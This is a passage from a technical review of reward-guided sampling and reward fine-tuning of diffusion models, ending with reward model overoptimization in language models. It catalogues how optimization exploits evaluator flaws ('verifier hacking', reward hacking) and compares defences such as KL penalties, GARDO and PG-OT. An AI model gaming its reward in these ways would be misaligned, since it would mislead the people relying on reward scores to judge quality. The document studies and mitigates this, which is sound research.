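A gentler version, soft best-of-N, picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{w\,r}$. As $N$ grows, its output approaches the tilted distribution. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that for finite $N$, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N exceeds that of the tilted distribution by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

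Selecting the best of several samples can also work when gradient guidance doesn't. *Are we really tilting?* gives an example of a generator with two equally likely clusters and a reward that is constant within each half of the line but higher in one. The reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient guidance still produces the better cluster only half the time. Best-of-N produces it with probability $1-2^{-N}$, or 94% with four samples.

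A test with FLUX had a similar outcome. The reward was a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that the picture clearly showed a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". It averaged 0.78 without reward guidance and 0.63 with it, so following the gradient seems to have lowered the reward it was meant to raise, although the margins of error are wide. Keeping the best of 16 samples raised the average to 0.90, with or without guidance.

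### Resampling partial images

Best-of-N spends most of its computation on images that it throws away. Particle methods drop unpromising ones early. Feynman–Kac steering, the version that Singhal and colleagues developed, works as follows:

1. Start $k$ images, called particles, from separate random noises.
2. At a few chosen steps, estimate each particle's clean image and compute its reward.
3. Draw $k$ particles with replacement, with a probability for each that grows exponentially with its estimated reward.
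4. Continue denoising, and at the end keep the particle with the highest reward.

If the weights from the whole run multiply to $e^{w\,r(x_0)}$, the particles' distribution approaches the tilted distribution as the number of particles $k$ grows. This holds even when the estimates for partial images are poor, but poor estimates require more particles.

Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward and checked the results with two measures they had not optimized. GenEval automatically tests whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, and HPS is another preference model.

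| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.187 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 2.4 |
| Gradient | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 20 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.737 | 0.52 | 0.265 | not reported |
| Four particles | 0.898 | 0.55 | 0.263 | 8.1 |
| Four particles with gradient | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 | 55 |

The gradient alone raised ImageReward by 0.48 but hardly changed GenEval or HPS. Best-of-4 raised ImageReward only slightly more, yet clearly improved both other measures. This is consistent with much of the gradient's gain being specific to ImageReward, though the comparison covers one gradient method and includes no human votes. Particles raised ImageReward more than best-of-4 did, and also improved GenEval further, but not HPS.

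A test without network errors shows most clearly how much the estimates for partial images matter. Christie, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance*, studied masked diffusion on artificial sequences that imitate protein design problems, for which they could compute every probability exactly. The usual shortcut for rating a partial sequence is to guess all the hidden tokens at once, each independently of the others. In the earlier example with "hot dog", "veggie burger", "hot bath" and "guard dog", independent guesses would produce an impossible phrase such as "veggie bath" 44% of the time.

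In Christie and colleagues' experiment, many guesses were also impossible sequences, and the reward gave no information about them. With 16 particles and sequences of 128 tokens, steering did no better than best-of-16, and sometimes worse. It did much better when they guessed the hidden tokens jointly, or when the reward gave impossible sequences credit for the parts that were right. Joint guesses need more passes through a real network, and a laboratory experiment can't give partial credit to a protein that doesn't form.

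### How far each method moves from the generator

Resampling can shift the output distribution further from the base model's than best-of-N can with the same number of images. Each selection among $k$ particles makes any outcome at most $k$ times as probable, and these factors multiply over successive selections. Singhal and colleagues resampled four times and then chose the best of four particles, which could make an outcome at most $4^5=1{,}024$ times as probable.

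| Method | Largest possible increase in an image's probability | Upper limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 times | 0.64 nats |
| Best-of-256 | 256 times | 4.55 nats |
| Four particles, five selections | 1,024 times | 6.93 nats |
| Gradient | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

Classifier guidance uses a gradient $g$ to shift each step by $w\Sigma g$, which adds $\tfrac12w^2g^\top\Sigma g$ nats of KL divergence. The average total over all steps is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the finished images. If each of 250 steps shifts the image by a fifth of the standard deviation of that step's noise, the total is 5 nats, a little more than the bound for best-of-256. Doubling every shift raises the total to 20 nats, and best-of-N would need over a billion images for its bound to be that high.

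Selection methods such as reranking only choose among images the generator already makes. A gradient can combine many small shifts into an image outside that range, where a reward model is least reliable. But a large KL divergence from the generator doesn't prove damage. Metzer and colleagues showed that any given gain in rating requires a minimum divergence, so a method that must stay close to the generator can't raise the rating much.

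### Search over starting noises

When a sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise alone determines the image, so choosing an image means choosing its starting noise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied such searches in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, using several evaluators, which they call verifiers. Random search is best-of-N sampling. Zero-order search repeatedly tries small changes to the current noise and keeps the best. A third method adds noise partway through sampling and keeps the most promising continuations.

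The first experiments used an ImageNet model without CFG and tried up to 256 starting noises for each image. The evaluators were classifiers based on CLIP and on DINO, a network whose features were learned without labels. As the search grew, Inception Score kept rising, but FID eventually began to worsen. Precision rose while recall fell, so the main cause was probably a loss of variety. Zero-order search reduced the problem by staying near its first noise, but the problem returned with larger steps.

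Ma and colleagues then applied the searches to FLUX with 200 varied prompts. Random search tried about 96 noises per prompt, or at most 3.6 nats. To score the images during the search, they used an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt, CLIP score, ImageReward, and an ensemble that averaged each image's rank under all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model not used in the search, graded the results from 0 to 100.

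| Evaluator used in the search | Aesthetic | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each evaluator's score rose most when the search used that evaluator. Searching for a higher aesthetic score lowered the CLIP score, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this overfitting to an evaluator's biases "verifier hacking". On another benchmark, which checks whether objects have the requested properties, searching with the aesthetic evaluator lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while searching with ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

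The damage was mild, as one would expect from a method that can only choose among images the generator can produce. Gemini's grade rose in every case and rose most with the ensemble, perhaps because an image that exploits one evaluator seldom ranks high with the other two. But the ensemble's gains were uneven across the five qualities Gemini graded. With 64 noises, originality rose by 7.8 points, emotional resonance by 5.4 and accuracy to the prompt by 4.5, while visual quality rose by only 0.6. Ma and colleagues used no human judges, so it is unclear how much of this people would notice.

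Using gradients to search the space of noises removes the protection. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined DNO, which changes the noise by following the reward's gradient back through the whole sampling process. When the prompt was for a fly and the reward was an aesthetic rating, DNO produced a highly rated picture with no fly. When the reward was for darkness, it produced an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that DNO's images break down into fine-grained artifacts within 30 steps of optimization for PickScore.

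The unchanged generator produced all these images, but from noise that random sampling would almost never draw. DNO already penalizes improbable noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this penalty is not enough because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their method instead penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of output images has moved. Its images received lower aesthetic ratings than DNO's, but people preferred them in 80.3% of direct comparisons.

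### Learning the correct guidance term

Some recent methods learn $h_t$ instead of differentiating the reward. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network that takes a partly denoised image and predicts the distribution of rewards the finished image could have. Averaging $e^{w\,r}$ over this distribution gives $h_t$, so the user can change $w$ without retraining.

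The training data are the difficult part. A network trained only on the generator's ordinary samples would be inaccurate on the guided ones, which is where the sampler uses it. Oertell and colleagues therefore repeat the following round:

1. Run the sampler with the current guidance up to a random step.
2. Finish the image without guidance and record its reward.
3. Add the result to the data from all earlier rounds and retrain the network.

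They prove that, for the best round, the expected KL divergence between the guided samples and the tilted distribution is at most

$$\varepsilon+C L^2\gamma_n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error from starting with pure Gaussian noise, and $C$ depends on the noise schedule. The term $\gamma_n$ is the gap between the average prediction loss over $n$ rounds and that of the best fixed predictor, and it shrinks toward zero if training goes well. The proof requires a bounded reward and a network that can represent the true reward distributions. It also assumes that the error in the gradient of $\log h_t$ is at most $L$ times the error in the predicted $h_t$. This last assumption is demanding, because the rippled classifier of Sahu and colleagues had nearly perfect probabilities but a useless gradient.

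With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method raised the median aesthetic rating from 5.62 to 6.31, compared with 6.11 for best-of-N. It took 6.06 seconds per image, almost the same as the 5.99 seconds without guidance.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) avoids the gradient condition. It learns $\log h_t$ from complete runs of the generator, then uses rejection sampling to propose ordinary denoising steps and accept those with higher values more often. If the values are exact and the reward is bounded, this samples from the tilted distribution. For text and other discrete data, *D-DOIT* (2026) proves that reweighting each step by the exact $h_t$ also produces the tilted distribution. In practice, it estimates the weights from a limited number of candidates, and the paper acknowledges that adding candidates can't remove a systematic error in the estimated values.

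Another option is an evaluator that works directly on noisy images. In *REPA-G*, Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues (2026) steer samples toward the features of a reference image. They use diffusion models whose internal features for a noisy image are trained to match DINOv2's features for the clean one. With a model that lacked this training, steering toward all the reference's features worsened FID from 45.0 to 71.4. The paper derives the tilted distribution under stated assumptions. Sampling from that distribution requires the similarity measured on a noisy image to agree with the average over finished images that defines $h_t$, and training the features to match doesn't ensure that.

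These guarantees all concern the distribution tilted by whatever reward the user supplies. When Oertell and colleagues rewarded small file sizes, their method came close to the best possible score. It did so by shrinking the subject or moving it to the edge of the frame in some images, and by simplifying the scene in others.

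## Fine-tuning diffusion models on reward models

Steering the sampler takes extra computation for every picture. Fine-tuning moves that computation into training, changing the diffusion model's weights until ordinary sampling produces pictures with high rewards. Policy-gradient training needs only a reward for each finished picture, whereas reward backpropagation also needs the reward's gradient, just as classifier guidance needs the classifier's. If both methods exploit the same kinds of weakness in a reward, access to its gradient can't be the main cause of the exploitation.

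### Denoising steps as actions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a series of decisions. In its method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), the model receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ at each step, and its action is to sample the next image $x_{t-1}$. The model gets the reward $r(x_0,c)$ only once the image is finished.

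The probability of a whole picture under a diffusion model is hard to compute, but each step draws from a Gaussian, whose density has a simple formula. The gradient of the average reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

The derivatives on the right involve only the diffusion model. The reward only multiplies them, so it can come from a program, an object detector or a person. Each round of training generates pictures, rates them, and makes the steps that produced highly rated pictures more probable. The next round uses new pictures.

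Many recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it generates a group of $G$ pictures and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage $A_i$ makes the steps behind a picture more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the full objective, which training maximizes:

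$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\kappa,1+\kappa)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of a step under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the picture. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change a step's probability by much in a single round. The KL term penalizes drift from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before fine-tuning. In theory, this penalty makes the tilted distribution with $w=1/\beta$ the optimum. If both models add noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and have means $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, the KL divergence for one step is $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$.

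GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when the pictures in a group are almost equally good, it trains on tiny differences that may be errors in the reward. For example, rewards of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 give advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, the same as rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

GRPO also gives every denoising step the same advantage, although only some steps may have caused the high reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) instead trains a critic to predict the average final reward from a noisy image, $\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t]$. The critic is a modified copy of the diffusion model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.391 with this critic and 0.378 with GRPO when the reward was the preference model HPSv2.1. It scored only 0.332 to 0.361 with critics that rated an estimate of the clean picture, perhaps because early estimates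 are blurry. A better critic helps the diffusion model get more reward from the same reward model, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

### Backpropagation through the sampler

When the reward is a neural network, training can use its gradient directly. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), which computes

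$$\nabla_\theta\,r\big(\text{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),\,c\big)$$

DRaFT backpropagates the reward's gradient through the finished image and the denoising steps to the diffusion model's weights. To save memory, it recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. It also uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only a low-rank matrix $BA$ that is added to it.

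Differentiating through all 50 sampling steps made the gradients explode. Clark and colleagues got better results by differentiating through only the last few steps, and using only the last step was the most compute-efficient. Their method, DRaFT, raised an aesthetic predictor's ratings of its images more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which in a corrected run needed 50,000 reward evaluations to reach 7.4 on a ten-point scale.

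AlignProp, another method from about the same time, also treats the sampler as one long differentiable function, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). The survey notes that human preference has no gradient, so both methods need a network such as ImageReward or CLIP to approximate it. Neither method can use a rule that only passes or fails a picture, because such a rule provides no useful gradient.

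DDPO and DRaFT avoid one weakness of training-free guidance because they apply the reward model only to finished pictures, not to blurry estimates of them.

### A catalogue of exploits

The table lists side effects that researchers have described for each kind of reward. The rewards include GenEval, which automatically checks a picture's contents, and a text-reading reward, which checks whether lettering in the picture matches the prompt.

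| Reward | Training method | What happened to the pictures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small file size | DDPO | Backgrounds disappeared and subjects became smooth | Black and colleagues |
| Large file size | DDPO | Fine noise and sharp edges appeared | Black and colleagues |
| Aesthetic predictor | DDPO | Realistic pictures became artistic drawings | Black and colleagues |
| Aesthetic predictor | DRaFT | Pictures became nearly identical | Clark and colleagues |
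| HPSv2 | DRaFT | Pictures became more colorful and less photorealistic | Clark and colleagues |
| Match between the prompt and a vision-language model's description | DDPO | Nearly all pictures became more cartoon-like or artistic | Black and colleagues |
| A classifier's probability for "cat" | DRaFT | Other animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures | Clark and colleagues |
| Text reading | GRPO | Pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds | He and colleagues |
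| GenEval | Critic-based | Backgrounds became simpler or disappeared | Liang and colleagues |

These descriptions come from sample pictures, so they don't show how often each fault occurs. The evaluator also wasn't mistaken in every case. File size is measured directly, and noise does make files larger. The aesthetic predictor was trained on human ratings in which the top pictures were mostly artwork, so high scores for drawings are consistent with its training data. In these cases fine-tuning increased what the reward measured at the expense of qualities it didn't measure. The cat-like textures are a clearer error by the evaluator, since the animals' shapes hardly changed.

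It is unclear whether the cartoons are an exploit. The prompts described animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, and Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data mostly showed such scenes as illustrations. They also suggest that the vision-language model, LLaVA, may recognize simple cartoons more easily, which would make the cartoons an exploit. Writing the requested words into the picture might also raise the score from such a model. Fort and Whitaker had to suppress such lettering when they optimized pixels against CLIP.

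Training on one prompt also changes what the model draws for others. The original model never drew a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably never have produced a useful reward. The model improved on it because training on other prompts carried over. Unwanted effects carry over too. Clark and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of three rewards, and it sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt called for a simple style.

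### Exploitation without the reward's gradient

Exploitation does not require access to the evaluator's gradient. DDPO and GRPO never differentiate the reward, yet together they account for five of the nine rows in the table. The text-reading exploit came from a reward that checks a rule about the finished image.

Policy-gradient training can also overoptimize a learned evaluator. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) used DDPO to raise the aesthetic rating of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.51 to 6.00. Four other automatic ratings fell: PickScore from 21.29 to 20.99, ImageReward from 0.916 to 0.897, HPSv2 from 0.280 to 0.266 and CLIP score from 0.243 to 0.239. The drops are small and people did not judge these images, but the aesthetic gain evidently did not carry over to the other evaluators.

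Training can find an exploit without using the reward model's gradient. Suppose a flaw with an unusually high reward appears in one picture in 1,000, and each round of training doubles its odds. After ten rounds it appears in about half of all pictures. Best-of-N would keep drawing from the original generator, where the flaw remains rare. A rarer flaw, appearing once in a million pictures, has only about a 5% chance of turning up in 50,000 samples. Policy-gradient training would probably miss it unless changes learned elsewhere made it more common, whereas the reward model's gradient can point toward it from the start.

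Access to the reward model's gradients makes optimization faster and may also change which exploits training finds. But even DRaFT's attack on the classifier produced visible textures rather than the static that comes from changing pixels directly. One likely reason is that DRaFT changes a generator's weights over many pictures, which gives it less freedom than an attack on a single picture. To test whether gradient access changes the kind of exploit as well as the speed, researchers could train the same generator with and without reward gradients, stop both runs at the same reward, and have people compare the pictures.

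### KL penalties and their cost

He and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a KL penalty with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows their results after 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the reward. GARDO is their own method. HPSv3 and PickScore were not used in training, and diversity measures how much pictures for the same prompt differ in the features of a separate network.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
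|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| The same with a KL penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training brought the GenEval score close to its maximum but worsened every other measure in the table. With the penalty, those measures held steady, and HPSv3 and PickScore improved, but GenEval rose only to 0.81 in the same number of steps. With the text-reading reward, 600 training steps raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.92 without the penalty and to 0.86 with it.

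The penalty can also make it harder to learn something new. He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training without a penalty, 27% with $\beta=0.01$, and 9% with $\beta=0.04$.

Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without a penalty at similar rewards and found similar faults in the pictures. They concluded that the penalty mainly delays exploitation rather than preventing it. They judged the pictures themselves and did not have other people vote.

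Their finding suggests that the penalized model in the GenEval table may have kept its HPSv3 rating partly because its GenEval score had risen only to 0.81. A fair comparison would use an unpenalized run stopped at the same score. The tilted distribution also gives a theoretical reason for caution. At $\beta=0.01$, the optimum multiplies the probability of an image, relative to one whose reward is 0.1 lower, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A penalty that weak allows a lot of exploitation if training continues long enough.

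Early stopping directly limits exploitation of the reward model, and Liang and colleagues still recommend it. But the reward keeps rising as the images get worse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. A person, or an evaluator not used in training, has to judge the images.

### Penalties only where the reward is doubtful

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to pictures with a suspicious reward. For each batch, it works as follows:

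1. Calculate what fraction of the other pictures each picture beats on the reward used in training.
2. Calculate the same fraction under two other evaluators, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and average the two results.
3. Subtract the average from the first fraction.
4. Apply the KL penalty to the pictures with the largest differences, which make up about 10% of the batch.

A picture that beats 95% of the batch on text reading, but only 20% on average under the other two evaluators, has a difference of 0.75 and is probably an exploit. The penalty for moving away from the original model applies only to the 10% of pictures with the largest differences.

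GARDO also makes the current model the new reference when the model has moved a set distance from the old reference, or after a set number of updates. It multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, which gives more weight to good pictures that look different from the others.

With GenEval as the reward, GARDO matched the score of 0.95 achieved without a penalty and recovered most of the lost HPSv3 rating. It generated ten objects correctly 38% of the time. Without the diversity term, HPSv3 reached only 8.61, so the selective penalty doesn't account for the whole recovery. With the text-reading reward, GARDO reached 0.92 accuracy and an HPSv3 rating of 9.75, slightly above the original model's 9.70. After 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell to 9.51.

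All these ratings came from other reward models, and two of the evaluators that He and colleagues reported had already helped to choose which pictures to penalize. HPSv3 and PickScore are better checks, but like GARDO itself, they would miss an exploit that fools preference models in general. Replacing the reference also means that the penalty no longer limits how far the model can eventually move from the original.

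### Several rewards and prompt-specific ceilings

Training on several rewards at once reduces the gain from an exploit that raises one reward but lowers another. When Liang and colleagues added the preference model HPS to GenEval, the pictures kept the requested objects and regained richer backgrounds. The exploits appeared later and were less severe, but they could still dominate in long runs. The evidence on picture quality is again the researchers' own inspection.

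Adding rewards slows progress on each one. With CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval weighted equally, the critic-based method reached 0.92 on GenEval instead of 0.98, and 0.313 on HPSv2.1 instead of 0.364. He et al. weighted text reading at 80%, aesthetic rating at 10% and ImageReward at 10%, without a KL penalty. Text reading improved much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the same three evaluators but optimizes only one.

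Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that prompts have different reward ceilings, and that pushing them all toward one global target during training leads to exploitation. The usual loss subtracts the weighted rewards from a constant, whose value can't be the problem because it doesn't affect the gradient. But the loss keeps pushing every picture toward a higher reward, even those already about as good as the prompt allows.

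Their method, PG-OT, first generates 50 pictures for each prompt. It keeps the reward combinations that no other picture matches or beats on every reward, which form the Pareto frontier. Training then moves new pictures' rewards toward points on this frontier. The loss is based on squared distance, so the gradient shrinks as a picture's rewards approach levels the original model has already reached. PG-OT computes the gradients with DRaFT, applied to the last two denoising steps.

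PG-OT also treats some reward models as more trustworthy than others. CLIP predicted human preferences correctly in 60% of comparisons, HPS in 73%, and two newer models, ICT and HP, in about 88%. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. During training, GPT-4o regularly checks the pictures for early signs of exploitation. If it finds any, the system removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. Once only the stronger reward models remain, the targets rise as the generator improves.

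Ten annotators judged this defence by comparing pictures on how well they followed the prompt and how attractive they looked. PG-OT won 76% of comparisons with the original model and 80% with a model trained on a weighted sum of four rewards. It won only 61% against a model trained on HP alone, so much of the benefit may come from choosing a good reward model. The study used 300 prompts, but all the reported win rates match fractions with a denominator of 93. If each rests on only 93 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

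### Training only some of the steps

Another group of defences limits which denoising steps are optimized for the reward. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Less, Achieve More* that early steps are too weakly connected to the final reward, while late steps mostly adjust details to raise the evaluator's score. The claim about late steps resembles Dinh and colleagues' result that late classifier guidance raised the guiding classifier's accuracy but barely changed that of an unrelated network.

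AdaScope begins training at the denoising step where the picture's match to the prompt starts to change steadily, and stops where further denoising no longer adds much reward. On average, it trained from about step 5 to step 32. The table compares DDPO with and without AdaScope after both reached the same reward. It uses LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, to measure variety.

| Target | Method | Hours of training | ImageReward | LPIPS |
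|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore of 22 | DDPO | 13.2 | 0.99 | 0.624 |
| PickScore of 22 | DDPO with AdaScope | 5.4 | 1.03 | 0.679 |
| Aesthetic rating of 7 | DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.581 |
| Aesthetic rating of 7 | DDPO with AdaScope | 5.2 | 1.03 | 0.672 |

This comparison at matched reward is more informative than one after equal training time, because a slower method can look safer just because it has optimized less. All these measures are automatic, however, and AdaScope did not help in every case. With another training method, D3PO, it lowered ImageReward from 0.89 to 0.76 at an aesthetic rating of 7.

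*Explore or Converge?*, by many of the same researchers, presents stage-guided per-step optimization (SGPO), which trains all the steps but with different goals at different stages. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, middle steps for scoring well on the preference reward, with a bonus for exploration, and late steps for staying close to the original model's picture. At an aesthetic rating of about 6, SGPO had a PickScore of 21.56 and an ImageReward of 0.998, both higher than the original model's. Some deterioration still appeared late in training. In a separate user study with PickScore as the reward, people preferred SGPO's pictures to those from two original models and from models trained with DDPO and GRPO.

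It is less certain that the late steps themselves cause exploitation. Clark and colleagues differentiated through only the last sampling step, but the trained weights changed images throughout sampling because every step uses the same network. An exploit can therefore affect steps that supplied no training signal.

### Undoing the optimization

A user who sees garish colors at a high guidance scale can lower $w$ and sample again. Fine-tuning, however, changes the model's weights, so an exploit of the reward model appears in ordinary samples, including those for prompts not used in training. Early stopping and KL penalties therefore have to limit such exploits during training.

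LoRA allows some control afterward. Since the original weights remain unchanged, a user can scale the learned addition:

$$W=W_0+\alpha BA$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ recovers the original model, and $\alpha=1$ applies the full fine-tuning. Values in between gave a smooth transition in sample images. Clark and colleagues found that scaling the LoRA weights this way reduced overfitting to the reward better than a KL penalty or early stopping, and suggested using $\alpha$ much like a guidance scale. But reducing $\alpha$ weakens useful changes along with harmful ones. It also requires access to the separate LoRA weights, so users lose this control if a developer releases only the combined weights.

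### Do reward-trained models still need CFG?

A diffusion model may no longer need CFG after reward training. When Clark and colleagues tested ReFL, an earlier method that also follows the reward's gradient, adding CFG during training made little difference to the final HPSv2 score. They suggested that fine-tuning may compensate for the missing guidance, much as a model can learn to imitate a guided model's output.

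Liang and colleagues trained and sampled without CFG in all their main experiments. Without CFG, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.20 on GenEval before training and 0.98 afterward. When they compared guidance scales, stronger CFG gave a higher initial reward but slower and less stable progress. Training at $w=0$ reached the highest final reward, while at $w=9$ the reward eventually declined.

These results show that a model can get high rewards without CFG, but neither comparison used human judges. Dropping CFG removes one source of saturated color, and Liang and colleagues report fewer such artifacts. However, *Guidance Matters* found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to both strongly guided images and saturated photographs, so training on that reward could make a model produce some of the same look even without CFG. DRaFT's results are consistent with this, since training with HPSv2 produced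 more colorful, less photorealistic pictures.

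## Language models, planning and arguments about AI alignment

Developers also optimize language models against reward models. Measuring how this affects true quality would take a great many human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the ratings of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth.

### True reward against distance

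The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used either best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to optimize a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and recorded the gold reward.

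Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model. With the initial model's gold reward set to zero, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Broadly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

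The horizontal axis of these curves, $d$, is closely related to the guidance scale $w$. Suppose the rewards of a generator's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting this distribution by $e^{w\,r}$ raises the average reward by $w\sigma^2$ and produces a KL divergence of $w^2\sigma^2/2$ from the original. Since $d$ is the square root of that divergence, it equals $w\sigma/\sqrt2$ under exact tilting, which is proportional to $w$.

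Larger proxies did less damage, because $\beta$ fell smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, and Liang and colleagues later found something similar for images. Gao and colleagues warned that their KL result might depend on their training settings.

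Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Some changes to a model's text increase the divergence without affecting either reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. The same caution applies to the limits given earlier for best-of-N, particles and gradients.

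Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent Gaussian noise $Z$, each unit of proxy reward gained brings an average gold gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, this is 0.75. The gain is smaller than the proxy indicates, but it is never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

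### What later work changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. These methods still overoptimize without a separate reward model, much as CFG still has an implicit classifier without a separate one.

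Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as choosing among Gaussian rewards with the help of $M$ comparisons. If the policy's KL divergence is at most $K$, its average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

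where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the bound, so the sensible amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the data. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 37%.

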